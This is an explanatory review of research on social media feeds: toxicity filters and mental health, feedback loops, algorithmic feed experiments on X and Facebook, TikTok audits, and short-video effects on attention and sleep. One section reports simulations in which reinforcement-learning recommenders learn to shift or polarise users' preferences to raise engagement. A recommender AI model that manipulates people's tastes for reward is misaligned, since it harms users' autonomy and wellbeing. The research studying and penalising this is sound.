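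The experiment had no group whose posts disappeared at random, so the filter might have reduced engagement simply by interfering with the feed. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested the effect of toxicity more directly by showing posts to another 4,120 people in a survey. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18%, although they earned nothing by doing so.

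People did not necessarily like the posts whose comments they opened. They rated a hateful post as less entertaining than a similar harmless one, and there were signs that they wanted more money to read others like it. They rated a post with swearing as more entertaining than a milder version and did not ask for more money. Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2025) acknowledges in *Essays on Economics of Media* that toxicity detectors can give too much weight to swearing. A filter may therefore hide some jokes along with the abuse.

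Advertising gives platforms a reason to keep posts that people dislike. *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) shows mathematically that an advertising-funded platform can profit from harmful content if that content makes people stay longer. In the model, a subscription platform does not have this incentive, because people would pay less for a service that harms them. The exception is when people value the platform because others use it.

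### The pull of the familiar

A system that predicts from past behaviour tends to favour the kinds of things a person already knows. If someone has watched a hundred bicycle repair videos and none about sailing, the system has good evidence of their interest in bicycles but must estimate their interest in sailing from other people's behaviour. Unless that estimate is high, sailing stays out of the feed, and the system collects no data that could correct the estimate. The videos are usually new to the viewer, since platforms such as X remove posts that people have already seen. The feed therefore offers new examples of familiar things, which may suit someone who likes to know roughly what is coming.

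Feeds do contain plenty of familiar politics. In a 2026 experiment on hiding toxic posts, described below, 48% of the toxic political posts that Democrats and Republicans received on Facebook favoured the user's own side, 11% favoured the other side, and the rest were ambiguous. On X, the figures were 44% and 15%. These figures cover only toxic posts, and they reflect both ranking and people's choices about whom to follow.

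It is less certain that familiarity keeps people on a platform. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite a Facebook experiment in which Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced the amount of like-minded content people saw and found no change in the time they spent on the site. If agreement were a large part of Facebook's appeal, that time should have fallen. The finding covers only like-minded content, so people might still want familiar hobbies, faces and jokes.

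Personalisation does not always narrow what people see. In the Netflix study described earlier, recommendations spread viewing across the whole audience over more titles than a list of hits would, though each viewer could still be watching a narrow range. In the earlier Twitter audit, feeds built from users' own ratings contained fewer tweets from the other political side. People therefore ask for some narrowing, and removing it would override their wishes.

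There is much less evidence that people find comfort in not having to choose. José Marichal's argument that people hand over their choices to escape anxiety remains untested. The experiments that turned off TikTok's personalisation do little to test it, because TikTok still chooses every video without personalisation. A better test would compare people's anxiety after an evening with a feed and after an evening of picking from a long list.

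### Whether a safer feed leaves people better off

In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) found that hiding hostile posts made people feel worse, even though such posts may hold attention partly because they are alarming. The researchers ran their experiment on Facebook, X and Reddit, first during the 2024 American election campaign and again in the summer of 2025.

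A browser extension hid toxic posts and comments from about 60% of participants. For the others, it hid either nothing or a similar amount of content chosen at random. Toxic posts fell from 7.75% of what people saw to 0.05%. Before the experiment and six weeks into it, participants answered standard questionnaires about anxiety and depression symptoms. The main analysis covers the 664 people who completed the second survey and used the extension.

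| Outcome after six weeks | Effect of hiding toxic content |
|---|---|
| Anxiety and depression symptoms combined | +0.15 standard deviations |
| Anxiety | +0.7 points on a 21-point scale |
| Depression | +1.0 point on a 27-point scale |
| Share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either | +12.1 percentage points |
| Loneliness | +0.34 standard deviations |

Hiding random posts had no detectable effect on symptoms compared with hiding nothing, so the harm seems to come from losing toxic posts in particular rather than posts in general. People with the toxicity filter were no more likely than others to report that their experience of social media had changed, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Symptoms were still 0.13 standard deviations higher at a twelve-week follow-up, although fewer people answered that survey.

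The average change is small. The 12-point rise sounds more dramatic, partly because one extra point can put someone over the cutoff for moderate symptoms. About 31% of participants were already above that cutoff at the start.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think that hostile posts also provide social contact. An angry post from a cousin or an old colleague is unpleasant, but it tells the reader what people they know are arguing about. Without such posts, the reader sees less rudeness but also less of those people. An angry post from someone on the reader's own political side may reassure them that others share their view.

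Several patterns fit this explanation. Symptoms rose among heavy users of Facebook and X but hardly at all among heavy users of Reddit, where people mostly gather around topics and have weaker personal ties. The effect was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers. It was clear among Democrats and Republicans but close to zero among independents. However, the researchers did not randomly assign politics or friends, so other differences between these groups could explain the patterns.

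The loneliness result supports the explanation most directly, but it comes from fewer people, about 170. The researchers added the loneliness questions partway through the project, so only the 2025 participants answered them both before and after the six weeks. When the researchers included later answers from the 2024 group, the estimate fell to 0.21 standard deviations, which is still a clear increase.

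They also considered whether toxic posts make readers feel virtuous by comparison. People with the filter rated themselves slightly less favourably relative to others, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The filter also did not make people less angry or lead them to think that discrimination was rarer, both of which might be expected if a cleaner feed made the world seem kinder.

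The sample limits how far the result applies. All participants were English-speaking Americans who used social media on a desktop computer and agreed to install the extension, which could not filter feeds on their phones. Of the 1,394 people who enrolled, fewer than half remained in the main analysis, though the filter did not make people more likely to drop out. About 70% of those who remained were Democrats or leaned Democratic. The two rounds of the experiment gave similar results, which makes a chance result less likely, but a finding this surprising still needs replication by another team.

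The filter also removed only one kind of threat. A polite post about a burglary would usually have stayed in the feed, so the experiment doesn't show that people need frightening news to feel well. It also doesn't show that social media is good for them. In an earlier experiment cited by the researchers, people who gave up Facebook for four weeks felt slightly better, by 0.09 standard deviations. Both findings can be true if some hostile posts on Facebook help people feel connected, but Facebook harms them in other ways, such as by encouraging them to compare themselves unfavourably with their friends.

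The researchers warn against using their result to argue for abandoning moderation. They measured the effect on people who read toxic posts, not on the people those posts attack. They cite evidence linking online hate speech to violence against minorities, and a German study in which stricter moderation reduced offline hate crimes. Weighing a modest rise in readers' symptoms against those harms would require measuring both.

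They suggest covering toxic posts with a warning that people can click past, letting users set their own threshold, or moderating posts from peers more lightly than those from public figures. With a warning, people would at least know that a friend had posted something and could decide whether to read it. The experiment tested none of these alternatives, and lighter moderation of peers could expose users to abuse from people they know.

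## How the feed and its users change each other

A feed and its user continually influence each other. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes one of China's largest short-video apps, where the average user gets about 400 videos a day and watches 120 of them for at least five seconds. The app sends videos in batches of 10 to 20 and records which ones the person watches, likes or swipes past. The recommender trains on these records, which changes the videos it selects next and, in turn, the records the person leaves.

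This feedback loop can magnify chance differences in what someone watches. Suppose someone likes cooking and gardening videos equally and tends to finish half of either kind. An app shows them ten of each, and by chance they finish six cooking videos and four gardening videos. The app then shows them 18 cooking videos and two gardening videos, and they finish half of each, which is nine cooking videos and one gardening video.

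They have now finished 15 cooking videos and five gardening videos, so a system that only counted finished videos would treat them as three times as keen on cooking. A better system would divide by the number shown, giving completion rates of 54% for cooking and 42% for gardening. Those rates are closer to the truth, but two new gardening videos are very little evidence for correcting the remaining error.

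### Three explanations for a narrower feed

If someone's feed fills with cooking videos, the system may have found a taste they already had. Or it may have narrowed the feed further than their tastes justify, or they may have come to like cooking more because they saw so much of it. People often confuse these explanations because each leaves the same record of someone watching many cooking videos. More variety would fix a feed that was too narrow, but it might not restore a taste that had changed.

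People also discover their tastes by trying things. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models this mathematically and finds that people learn little if the things they try always share the same features. Someone who has only seen funny cooking videos can't tell whether they like the cooking or the jokes, and their viewing history doesn't give the software enough data to distinguish the two.

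Studies conflict on whether recommendations narrow people's choices. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) cites some in which recommendations widened the range each person explored but concentrated demand across all users on fewer items. It also cites others in which individuals' choices became more alike.

### How a system could gain by changing people

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) models mathematically how feeds might change people's tastes. It represents a person's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers, *u*ₜ, and each item as another list, *x*. The item's value to the person is *u*ₜ · *x*. X uses the same calculation to match posts to people, but in this model the person's list changes over time.

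At each step the system offers a selection, the person picks an item, and the selection influences their next preferences. An induced preference shift is the change that a particular recommender would cause, which researchers can estimate by comparing how the same person's preferences would develop under different recommenders. The chance of picking an item is proportional to

e^(*β* × the item's value),

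where *β* measures how predictable the person is. At zero they pick at random, and at high values they nearly always pick their favourite.

Predictable people are easier to keep engaged. Suppose the system offers a person two items, worth 1 and 0 to them. If *β* is 1, they pick the better one 73% of the time, so their average choice yields 0.73 units of engagement. If *β* is 4, they pick it 98% of the time, and the average rises to 0.98.

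Now suppose the system can make someone more predictable by showing them less appealing items for ten rounds, losing 0.5 units in each round. A system rewarded only for the next response would never do this. Over a hundred rounds, however, the system would lose 5 units in the first ten and gain about 0.25 in each of the other 90, or about 22.5 in total. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward over many steps, can find this strategy without anyone intending it.

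Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users, who became more predictable if their preferences moved in certain directions. The users also tended to adopt "convenient" preferences, meaning ones the feed was likely to satisfy. The table shows total engagement, then the value of the same choices according to two other sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by users' original preferences | Value by the preferences they would have had with random recommendations |
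|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for the next response | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Rewarded over the long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Rewarded over the long run, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but what users chose had no value to them by their original preferences. The penalty largely prevented this, though it reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that loss slight, but companies run A/B tests to find gains of a fraction of a percent. The penalised system did well partly because the researchers trained it on the same measures they used to judge it.

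Both comparisons are imperfect standards. Judging by original preferences would count learning to love opera as a loss, and few people would choose to have a random feed shape their tastes. Carroll and colleagues use these standards to flag large shifts for investigation, not to establish that a shift is harmful.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a simulation in which the same incentive leads to political polarisation. The recommender made 30 recommendations from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. It learned to show left-wing users mostly right-wing posts in the second quarter of the session, although these users rarely clicked on them. This made the users more partisan, so they clicked more often when the recommender went back to left-wing posts.

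Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that opposing posts make people more partisan, and Carroll and colleagues chose conditions that reward manipulation. Their simulations therefore show that a system can find a manipulative strategy if one exists, but not that any real platform has found one. Real people may also resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who adjust how much recommended content they consume, and finds conditions under which recommendations eventually stop influencing their opinions directly.

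Many real ranking models predict only immediate responses, so their training doesn't directly reward planning ahead. But the companies choose the weights partly by whether people are still using the app weeks later. If one setting changed people's tastes in a way that brought them back more often, engineers would probably keep it without knowing why it worked. In the simulation, even the recommender that optimised only for immediate responses shifted preferences somewhat.

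### The sleep reminders that kept people up

Luo, Yao and Zhang studied a real case in which the feedback loop seems to have reversed a campaign's effect. The Chinese app recruited 28 celebrities to record friendly videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to bed. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it added a small bonus to these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The bonus ended for each user after one reminder had appeared in their feed.

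The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group with the bonus, and total use was 2.18% higher. These averages include the many people who never received a reminder. Among those who received one because of the bonus, late-night use rose by an estimated 93% and total use by 13.5%.

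After the campaign ended, total use stayed 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks before the difference faded. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. People who never opened the app at night showed no effect, as expected, because the bonus applied only at night.

Luo and colleagues think the campaign revealed an interest in celebrity videos that the algorithm had missed because it had rarely shown them to people. In their model, updating recommendations carries a penalty, so the system ignores weak evidence and stays in what they call an "inaction zone". The reminder made the system show something different, and the person's response provided enough evidence to change later recommendations.

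The later feeds give this account some support, because a reminder that only amused people for a night would not be expected to change their feeds for weeks. Over the next eight weeks, the share of recommended videos about games rose by 3.9%, anime by 2.5% and sport by 1.3%, while books fell by 2.4% and cars by 1.8%. These are relative changes, so games went from 3.92% of the feed to about 4.07%. Topics that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in people's feeds before the campaign generally gained most.

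Other findings fit less well. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6%, far less than games. The researchers predicted that feeds would change most for people who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates were in line with this prediction, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Games and anime may also be more popular at 3 a.m., in which case people who stayed up later would have got more of them because their habits had changed, not because the system had detected an old interest.

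Luo and colleagues considered whether the celebrities had worked as advertising for the app. People became more likely to watch recommended videos on almost every topic, which could mean either that the recommendations matched their interests better or that people liked the app more. Live-stream viewing did not change, which counts against the second explanation, but the researchers say they cannot rule it out completely.

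Even if the algorithm found a taste people already had, serving it did not necessarily help them. The experiment recorded what people watched, but not how they slept or whether they were glad they had stayed up. A company that tests a reminder to take a break needs to check how the feed changes afterwards, because the reminder also generates training data.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

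An experiment on X gives better evidence that a feed can change people's views. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, Nature, 2026) studied 4,965 American users in the summer of 2023. At the start, 76% used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

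This let them measure the effects of switching the algorithm on for people who had been without it and off for people who were used to it. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
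| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm off had no statistically significant effects. Switching it on moved people's opinions to the right on current issues but didn't change which party they supported or how they felt about the other side. The change seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved.

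Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed posts from news organisations 58% less often and posts from political activists 27% more often. It was 20% more likely to show conservative posts and 3% more likely to show liberal posts.

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasts because the algorithm introduces people to new accounts, which they then follow. Among people who had started with the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account. They would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts if they had gone back to the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off did not make people unfollow anyone, so they kept seeing posts from those accounts.

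The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the change in opinions. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only about 550 of the people who started on the chronological feed, so 3.7 percentage points amounts to about ten people. New follows probably explain only part of the effect. Some people may have changed their minds and had no reason to return to their earlier opinions.

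Participants had also chosen their original feed themselves, and those on the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated. The results held after adjusting for these differences, but people who deliberately turn off an algorithm may react differently when they have to use one. The experiment took place about a year before Elon Musk endorsed Trump, and X has changed its algorithm many times since, so the size and direction of the effect may be different now.

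### Why the 2020 test found no change in attitudes

Before the X experiment, the best-known test of a feed algorithm was *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess and colleagues, 2023), which found no political effect. Academics worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed during the 2020 American election.

Participants with a chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platforms than those who kept the algorithm. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms in 2020 Election*, the chronological group spent 37% more time each day than the average American user, while the algorithm group spent 73% more. Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies* notes that the chronological group moved some of the time they saved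 to TikTok and YouTube.

They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

The X experiment suggests that the Meta test, which many people took as evidence that feed algorithms don't influence politics, may have missed an influence because it only switched the algorithm off. Participants had already used ranked feeds, many of them for years, and kept the friends, pages and accounts they had gathered in that time. If the algorithm had influenced their views, a few months without it might not have undone the effect. Switching off X's algorithm didn't change attitudes either.

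This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it on Facebook. Facebook users' networks consisted more of people they knew, whom they would probably have added even without the algorithm. Facebook's ranking may also never have favoured one political side, as X's did in 2023. To test the explanation there, researchers would need Facebook users who had never had a ranked feed, and few exist.

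### How quickly TikTok's feed narrows

TikTok gives new users a feed before they follow anyone, so researchers can create accounts and observe the feedback loop from the start. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, did this with automated accounts on the mobile app. Each account searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting and watched 25 videos from the results. It then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on its topic and skipping the rest.

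Cooking and sports betting each reached 44.5% of the 200 videos, and fitness reached 38%. In the feeds of accounts that skipped every video, 8.5% of videos were about cooking, 1.5% were about sports betting and 1.5% were about fitness. For someone who gets 400 videos a day, 200 is half a day's viewing.

The researchers then copied the accounts' viewing histories to new accounts, to compare the effects of different behaviour from the same starting point. In one test, cooking made up 30.5% of the next videos shown to accounts that kept watching it. Skipping cooking videos reduced this to 16%, and pressing "Not Interested" reduced it to 4.75%, about as low as in a feed with no history. But users have to open the share menu or hold down on the video to find the button.

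In 15 further runs, the researchers had some accounts start watching their old topic again. The topic returned in 11 of the 15 runs after a period of skipping, and in five after a period of pressing "Not Interested". Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse. The term fits someone trying to stay away from betting, but the same response is useful to someone who has started to enjoy cooking again. TikTok's algorithm cannot distinguish these two cases from viewing alone.

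Few people behave like these accounts, which had one interest and skipped everything else, so real feeds are probably less narrow. *AutoLike* (2025) describes a study of real users' data in which TikTok personalised only 30% to 50% of the videos they saw.

Researchers disagree about which actions influence the feed most. In the audit mentioned earlier, *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022), Boeker and Urman found that following an account had the largest effect. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues repeated this and other audits in early 2025 for *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025). They found that watching a video had the largest effect, and that watching for longer or more than once increased it.

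The difference may come from a change in TikTok's algorithm or from the methods. Mosnar and colleagues found that following accounts did not seem to work on TikTok's website even for ordinary users, and that choosing another measure of personalisation could reverse a result. An audit of TikTok is therefore best read as describing one version of the app at one time.

### From body positivity to weight loss

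A feed can also move from one topic to another that the person would rather avoid. In *Social Media, Body Image, and Economic Decisions* (2024), Solheim and Wang planned to recruit 875 young women who used TikTok and randomly assign them to watch creators of particular body sizes. The registration of their follow-up study, *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media* (2026), reports that social media algorithms suggested more weight-loss content to users who showed an interest in body positivity, a movement that encourages people to accept their bodies as they are.

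They do not say how much more, so the finding may be important or trivial in practice. It could happen because software that groups videos by who watches them will place two topics close together if they attract the same viewers, even if one opposes the other. People worried about their weight might watch both diet advice and videos that reassure them about their bodies, so someone who came for reassurance would then get diet advice.

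The researchers planned a follow-up to find out whether this matters to viewers. They would ask at least 1,000 women aged 18 to 26 how much they would pay to exclude weight-loss videos, then check whether those who wanted to avoid the videos actually skipped them. If people watch videos they would pay to exclude, the feed will keep showing them more.

### Whether feeds lead people down rabbit holes

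A "rabbit hole" is a series of recommendations that leads someone from an ordinary interest to ever narrower or more extreme material. European regulators have used the term about TikTok, in a case covered in a later section. The term combines claims about how narrow feeds become, how extreme they become and how they affect people's beliefs, and the evidence for these claims differs a great deal.

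TikTok's feed can quickly narrow around a topic, and the case of Chase Nasca, described earlier, shows that the topic can be a distressing one. But a feed that fills with cooking videos has only narrowed; it hasn't escalated, as it would if it showed a series of increasingly dangerous diets.

Evidence is mixed on whether recommendations become more extreme. Mosnar and colleagues cite studies in which following a chain of recommendations led away from reliable sources and towards extreme content. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), however, cites research that found no evidence of rabbit holes leading to extreme content on topics such as war and mental health. Gauthier and colleagues also cite several studies of Google Search and YouTube that found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which people see only material that matches their existing views.

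Part of the disagreement arises because researchers measured different things. *AutoLike* describes a study that started from known radical YouTube channels and followed the recommendations. This method can show that recommendations lead to extreme videos, but not how many people follow them there. Studies of ordinary users can show that few people do, but their averages may hide serious harm to a small group.

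The claim that feeds make people's beliefs more extreme has the least support. In the X experiment, an algorithm changed opinions on particular issues within seven weeks but did not increase hostility between the parties. Seven weeks may be too short to change something as stable as party loyalty, and people who are unusually vulnerable to extreme material would be hard to detect in a sample of that size.

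People can also get out of a narrow feed. Mosnar and colleagues cite several studies in which accounts escaped by deliberately watching something else, but most of those accounts were automated and could skip a video every time without being tempted. A person trying to give up betting videos has to resist them while the feed still offers them, and even an occasional lapse gives the system new evidence of interest.

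## Effects on attention, time and sleep

Researchers use "attention" to mean several things. It can mean the time people give to a screen, which platforms sell to advertisers, or sustained attention, the ability to stay on one task. Psychologists often test sustained attention by having people respond to a long, dull series of pictures. Some experiments test prospective memory, remembering to do something later, such as taking a pill with dinner. Others measure how fast people move from one thing to the next, or how well they prepare for a change of task. A person can do badly on one of these and well on another, and someone who watches TikTok for three hours every evening may concentrate well at work the next day.

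There is fairly good evidence that short videos increase the time people spend on their phones. The evidence that they weaken concentration is more mixed, and most of the experiments measured it only in the minutes just after watching.

### Short videos and poor concentration

People who say that short videos ruin attention often cite *Feeds, feelings, and focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 71 studies with 98,299 participants. People who were more engaged with short videos tended to do worse on measures of cognition, with a correlation of −0.34. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and squaring it gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, here about 12%. The correlation was −0.38 for attention and −0.41 for inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse. The links with memory and language were weak, and there was no link with reasoning.

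Most of the 98,299 participants were in studies of mental health. Brown (2025), in *Study: Short-Form Video Isn't Rotting Your Brain*, pointed out that only 14 of the studies measured cognition, all in China. Brown also noted how much the result depends on the way researchers measured short-video use.

| Measure of short-video use | Correlation with cognition |
|---|---|
| Time spent watching | −0.20 |
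| Addiction (habitual use that is hard to control) | −0.37 |
| Intensity (emotional attachment to the app) | −0.55 |

Brown argues that if watching damaged people's minds, those who watched longest should do clearly worse. But viewing time was the measure most weakly linked to performance. Brown thinks it more likely that people with poor self-control find it harder to stop watching. Addiction questionnaires include questions about failures of self-control, so their scores are likely to be related to inhibitory control.

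That is a good objection to the headline figure, but the weak link with viewing time is less reassuring than Brown suggests. Dolan (2025) reports in *Large meta-analysis links TikTok and Instagram Reels to poorer cognitive and mental health* that many of the studies asked people to estimate their own viewing. People are bad at estimating this, and random errors in their estimates make a correlation look weaker than it is.

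The larger problem is that most of the studies measured people only once, so they cannot show whether short videos make people distractible, distractible people like short videos, or something else, such as stress, leads to both. Nguyen and colleagues report that only about 10% of the studies took other social media use into account, so some of the effects attributed to short videos may come from Instagram photos or group chats. Brain scans don't establish the cause either. Dolan describes a study in which students with high short-video addiction scores had more grey matter in regions involved in reward, but those differences could have existed before the students started using the app.

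Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fast, stimulating clips could make slower tasks feel dull, while the steady supply of small rewards could train people to swipe as soon as they lose interest. Their meta-analysis doesn't test this idea, but it cites one study that tested something similar. In *Understanding the Effects of Short-Form Videos on Sustained Attention*, Lin, Chung and colleagues (2024) found that heavier users had poorer sustained attention in a survey, but that watching short videos did not significantly change it in a longer experiment. These results are consistent with distractible people being drawn to the videos, though one null result cannot rule out a small effect of the videos on attention.

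### More time on the phone

In *Impact of Short-Form Videos on Screentime and Sleep*, Agarwal and Ananthakrishnan (2026) studied whether short videos add to people's screen time. They used detailed records of what nearly 7,000 American Android users did on their phones before and after they started using TikTok. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in people affected by something with the change over the same period in people who weren't.

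Heavy TikTok users spent an extra 221 minutes a week on their phones, or about 32 minutes a day. They also spent less time on games and other social media, so they must have watched TikTok for more than 32 minutes a day. Light users' screen time did not change.

The difference in screen time between heavy and light users is partly a result of how the researchers defined the groups. They sorted people by how much they used TikTok after joining, and people who use any new app heavily are likely to end up with more screen time. People also chose whether and when to join. Someone might install TikTok during a school holiday or after losing a job, when they would have used their phone more anyway.

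Maarouf, Greene and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Form Video Platforms Drive Mobile Usage*, dealt with the second problem by comparing people who joined TikTok with people who joined Instagram or Facebook, so that both groups had just taken up a new app. They used data on 1,764 members of a representative American panel, from before Instagram and Facebook had their own short videos.

Joining TikTok increased total phone use by up to 17% more than joining the other apps did, or up to about 40 minutes a day for someone who uses a phone for four hours. The average time people spent away from their phones fell by 20%, but the number of times they picked them up each day did not change consistently. The effect was larger among people who had previously used their phones less, which suggests that TikTok doesn't only affect people who were already heavy phone users.

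People who choose TikTok over Instagram may still differ in ways the researchers could not measure. But two teams using different comparisons both found that TikTok adds to total phone use as well as replacing time on other apps, which makes the finding fairly solid.

### Later bedtimes

Agarwal and Ananthakrishnan found that screen time rose most late at night, and that heavy users went to bed later and slept moderately less. But Maarouf and colleagues found significant increases only in the daytime.

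Both could be right. Instagram and Facebook also keep people up, so a comparison with people joining those apps would show only how much more sleep people lose to TikTok. An effect limited to heavy users could also disappear in an average across everyone who joined. And the second sample was much smaller, so a modest effect at night may have gone undetected.

Agarwal and Ananthakrishnan also had to infer sleep from when people touched their phones. Suppose someone used to watch television until midnight and now watches TikTok until midnight. The phone's records would make their bedtime look later, even though they still go to sleep at the same time. A wristband that records movement would distinguish this from a real change in bedtime.

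Poor sleep may also lead to more scrolling. PsyPost's *Poor sleep and endless video scrolling form a predictable behavioral loop* describes research in which daytime tiredness seemed to make people watch more videos. Self-control may also affect how much people scroll. The University of Kansas' *Students with lower self-control tend to procrastinate with short-form video* reports a study in which students' sleep suffered but their grades did not.

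### Forgetting what one meant to do

In *Short-Form Videos Degrade Our Capacity to Retain Intentions*, Chiossi, Haliburton and colleagues (2023) tested prospective memory in 60 young adults in Germany. Participants decided whether strings of letters were real words, and had to remember to press a special key whenever the word for blue, purple or green appeared. During a ten-minute break halfway through, some scrolled through their own TikTok or Twitter feed, some watched one YouTube video, and some rested without a screen.

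People in the TikTok group pressed the right special key 80% of the time before the break and 49% afterwards. The other three groups did not get significantly worse. All four groups remained about as good at recognising words, so the TikTok group had not simply stopped trying.

A fall of 31 percentage points after ten minutes is very large, and the true effect is probably smaller, because each group had only about 15 people. The researchers also assigned each person either to rest or to the app they already used most, so that their feeds would be personalised. Differences between the TikTok and Twitter groups may therefore partly reflect differences between the people who prefer each app.

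Zhai, Guo and Wang (2026), in *The Influence of Short-Video Usage on Prospective Memory*, found a smaller effect in 106 Chinese students. Half watched their usual short-video app for 40 minutes, and half watched long videos, which they could change only every ten minutes. Both groups then judged colours while trying to remember to press the space bar at certain cues. The short-video group remembered 47% of the time and the long-video group 62%, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Each person saw only four cues, so the short-video group missed about 0.6 more cues per person on average.

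In a second experiment, 64 students had to remember one word instead of two. The short-video group scored 51% and the long-video group 60%, which was not a significant difference. Zhai and colleagues concluded that having one simple thing to remember protects people from the effect. But the nine-point gap is not very different from the 15-point gap in the first experiment, and the second experiment had fewer students, so it may have been less able to detect the same effect.

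The researchers had also predicted that short videos would impair only the harder kind of memory task, in which people have to keep watching for particular words. But the videos did about as much harm when people only had to notice red lettering. This result fits poorly with the theory that people are still thinking about the videos and so have less attention to spare for the task. The researchers also excluded people who completely forgot what they had intended to do, even though the experiment was meant to measure forgetting.

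The pace of switching may explain some of these results. *Context-switching in short-form videos* (Barton and Smyth, 2025) describes an experiment with 45 people in three groups. One group could switch between short videos as often as they liked, another could switch only a limited number of times, and the third watched no videos. Memory for things people intended to do got worse in the first group and better in the second. If the result holds up in larger samples, the harm comes from rapid switching, and a person could avoid some of it by watching each clip to the end. However, the second group's improvement is puzzling, because nobody had a good reason to expect a few short videos to help.

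### Reading, learning and changing tasks

Short videos also seem to affect how people read straight afterwards. San Diego State University's *SDSU study links TikTok scrolling to poor study focus* (2025) describes an experiment in which half of 242 students browsed their own TikTok feeds for five minutes before reading ten news articles. Eye tracking showed that their eyes moved across the text faster than those of students who started reading immediately.

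The university describes this as lower focus, but the TikTok group did not reread the text noticeably more often, and the researchers did not test what anyone remembered. People who read faster may take in less, or they may be skimming articles they would have skimmed anyway. The other group had no break, so five minutes of any entertainment might have had the same effect.

Another experiment tested what people learned from the videos themselves. According to PsyPost, researchers showed 180 students ten minutes of travel footage, either as one continuous documentary or as a series of short clips. Both versions had the same facts and the same number of spoken words. The students thought they were taking a break, but were then given a surprise quiz. Those who had seen the clips scored lower. This is good evidence that the format makes information harder to absorb, but it doesn't show that people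 concentrate less well on whatever they do next.

*Swiping Disrupts Switching* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how short videos affect people's ability to switch between tasks, using 72 students in Beijing. For 30 minutes, one group swiped through short clips, one watched a nature documentary and one sat quietly. The students then judged whether each number in a series was odd or even, or whether it was above or below five, depending on a symbol they were shown. Sometimes they got an extra half-second to prepare, which helped the documentary and no-video groups but not the short-video group.

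The groups did not differ significantly in overall speed or accuracy when they had to change tasks. The statistics published for the main result fit an experiment in which 24 people each tried all three activities, but this one used three separate groups of 24. The researchers would need to redo the analysis before anyone relied on that result.

At least one short experiment found no evidence that watching TikTok harms attention. For *Attention in the Age of Tiktok*, a master's thesis, Sutrisno (2025) had some people watch TikTok and others complete a puzzle. Both groups then took the Attention Network Test, a standard measure of how well people stay alert, direct their attention and ignore distractions. Their scores did not differ significantly on any of the three, and people who had recently spent more time on TikTok did no worse.

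These results are compatible if short videos briefly disrupt some abilities, such as holding an intention in mind, but not others. Small experiments also tend to produce mixed results like these when the true effect is slight, because some find a large difference by chance and others find none. In either case, a lapse a few minutes after watching is not evidence of a lasting decline, since an argument or an exciting football match may also distract a person briefly.

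### Two weeks without mobile internet

*Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer experiment on whether people concentrate better when they have less access to their phones. The 467 participants were American and Canadian iPhone users who agreed to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and use the internet on a computer. One group started immediately, and the other started two weeks later.

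Average phone use in the first group fell from 314 to 161 minutes a day. The researchers measured sustained attention with a five-minute test in which people pressed a key when they saw a picture of a city and did not press it when they saw a picture of a mountain.

| Outcome, both groups combined | Improvement after two weeks |
|---|---|
| Sustained attention | 0.23 |
| Subjective well-being | 0.45 |
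| Mental health | 0.56 |
| Hours of sleep, as people reported them | 0.14 |

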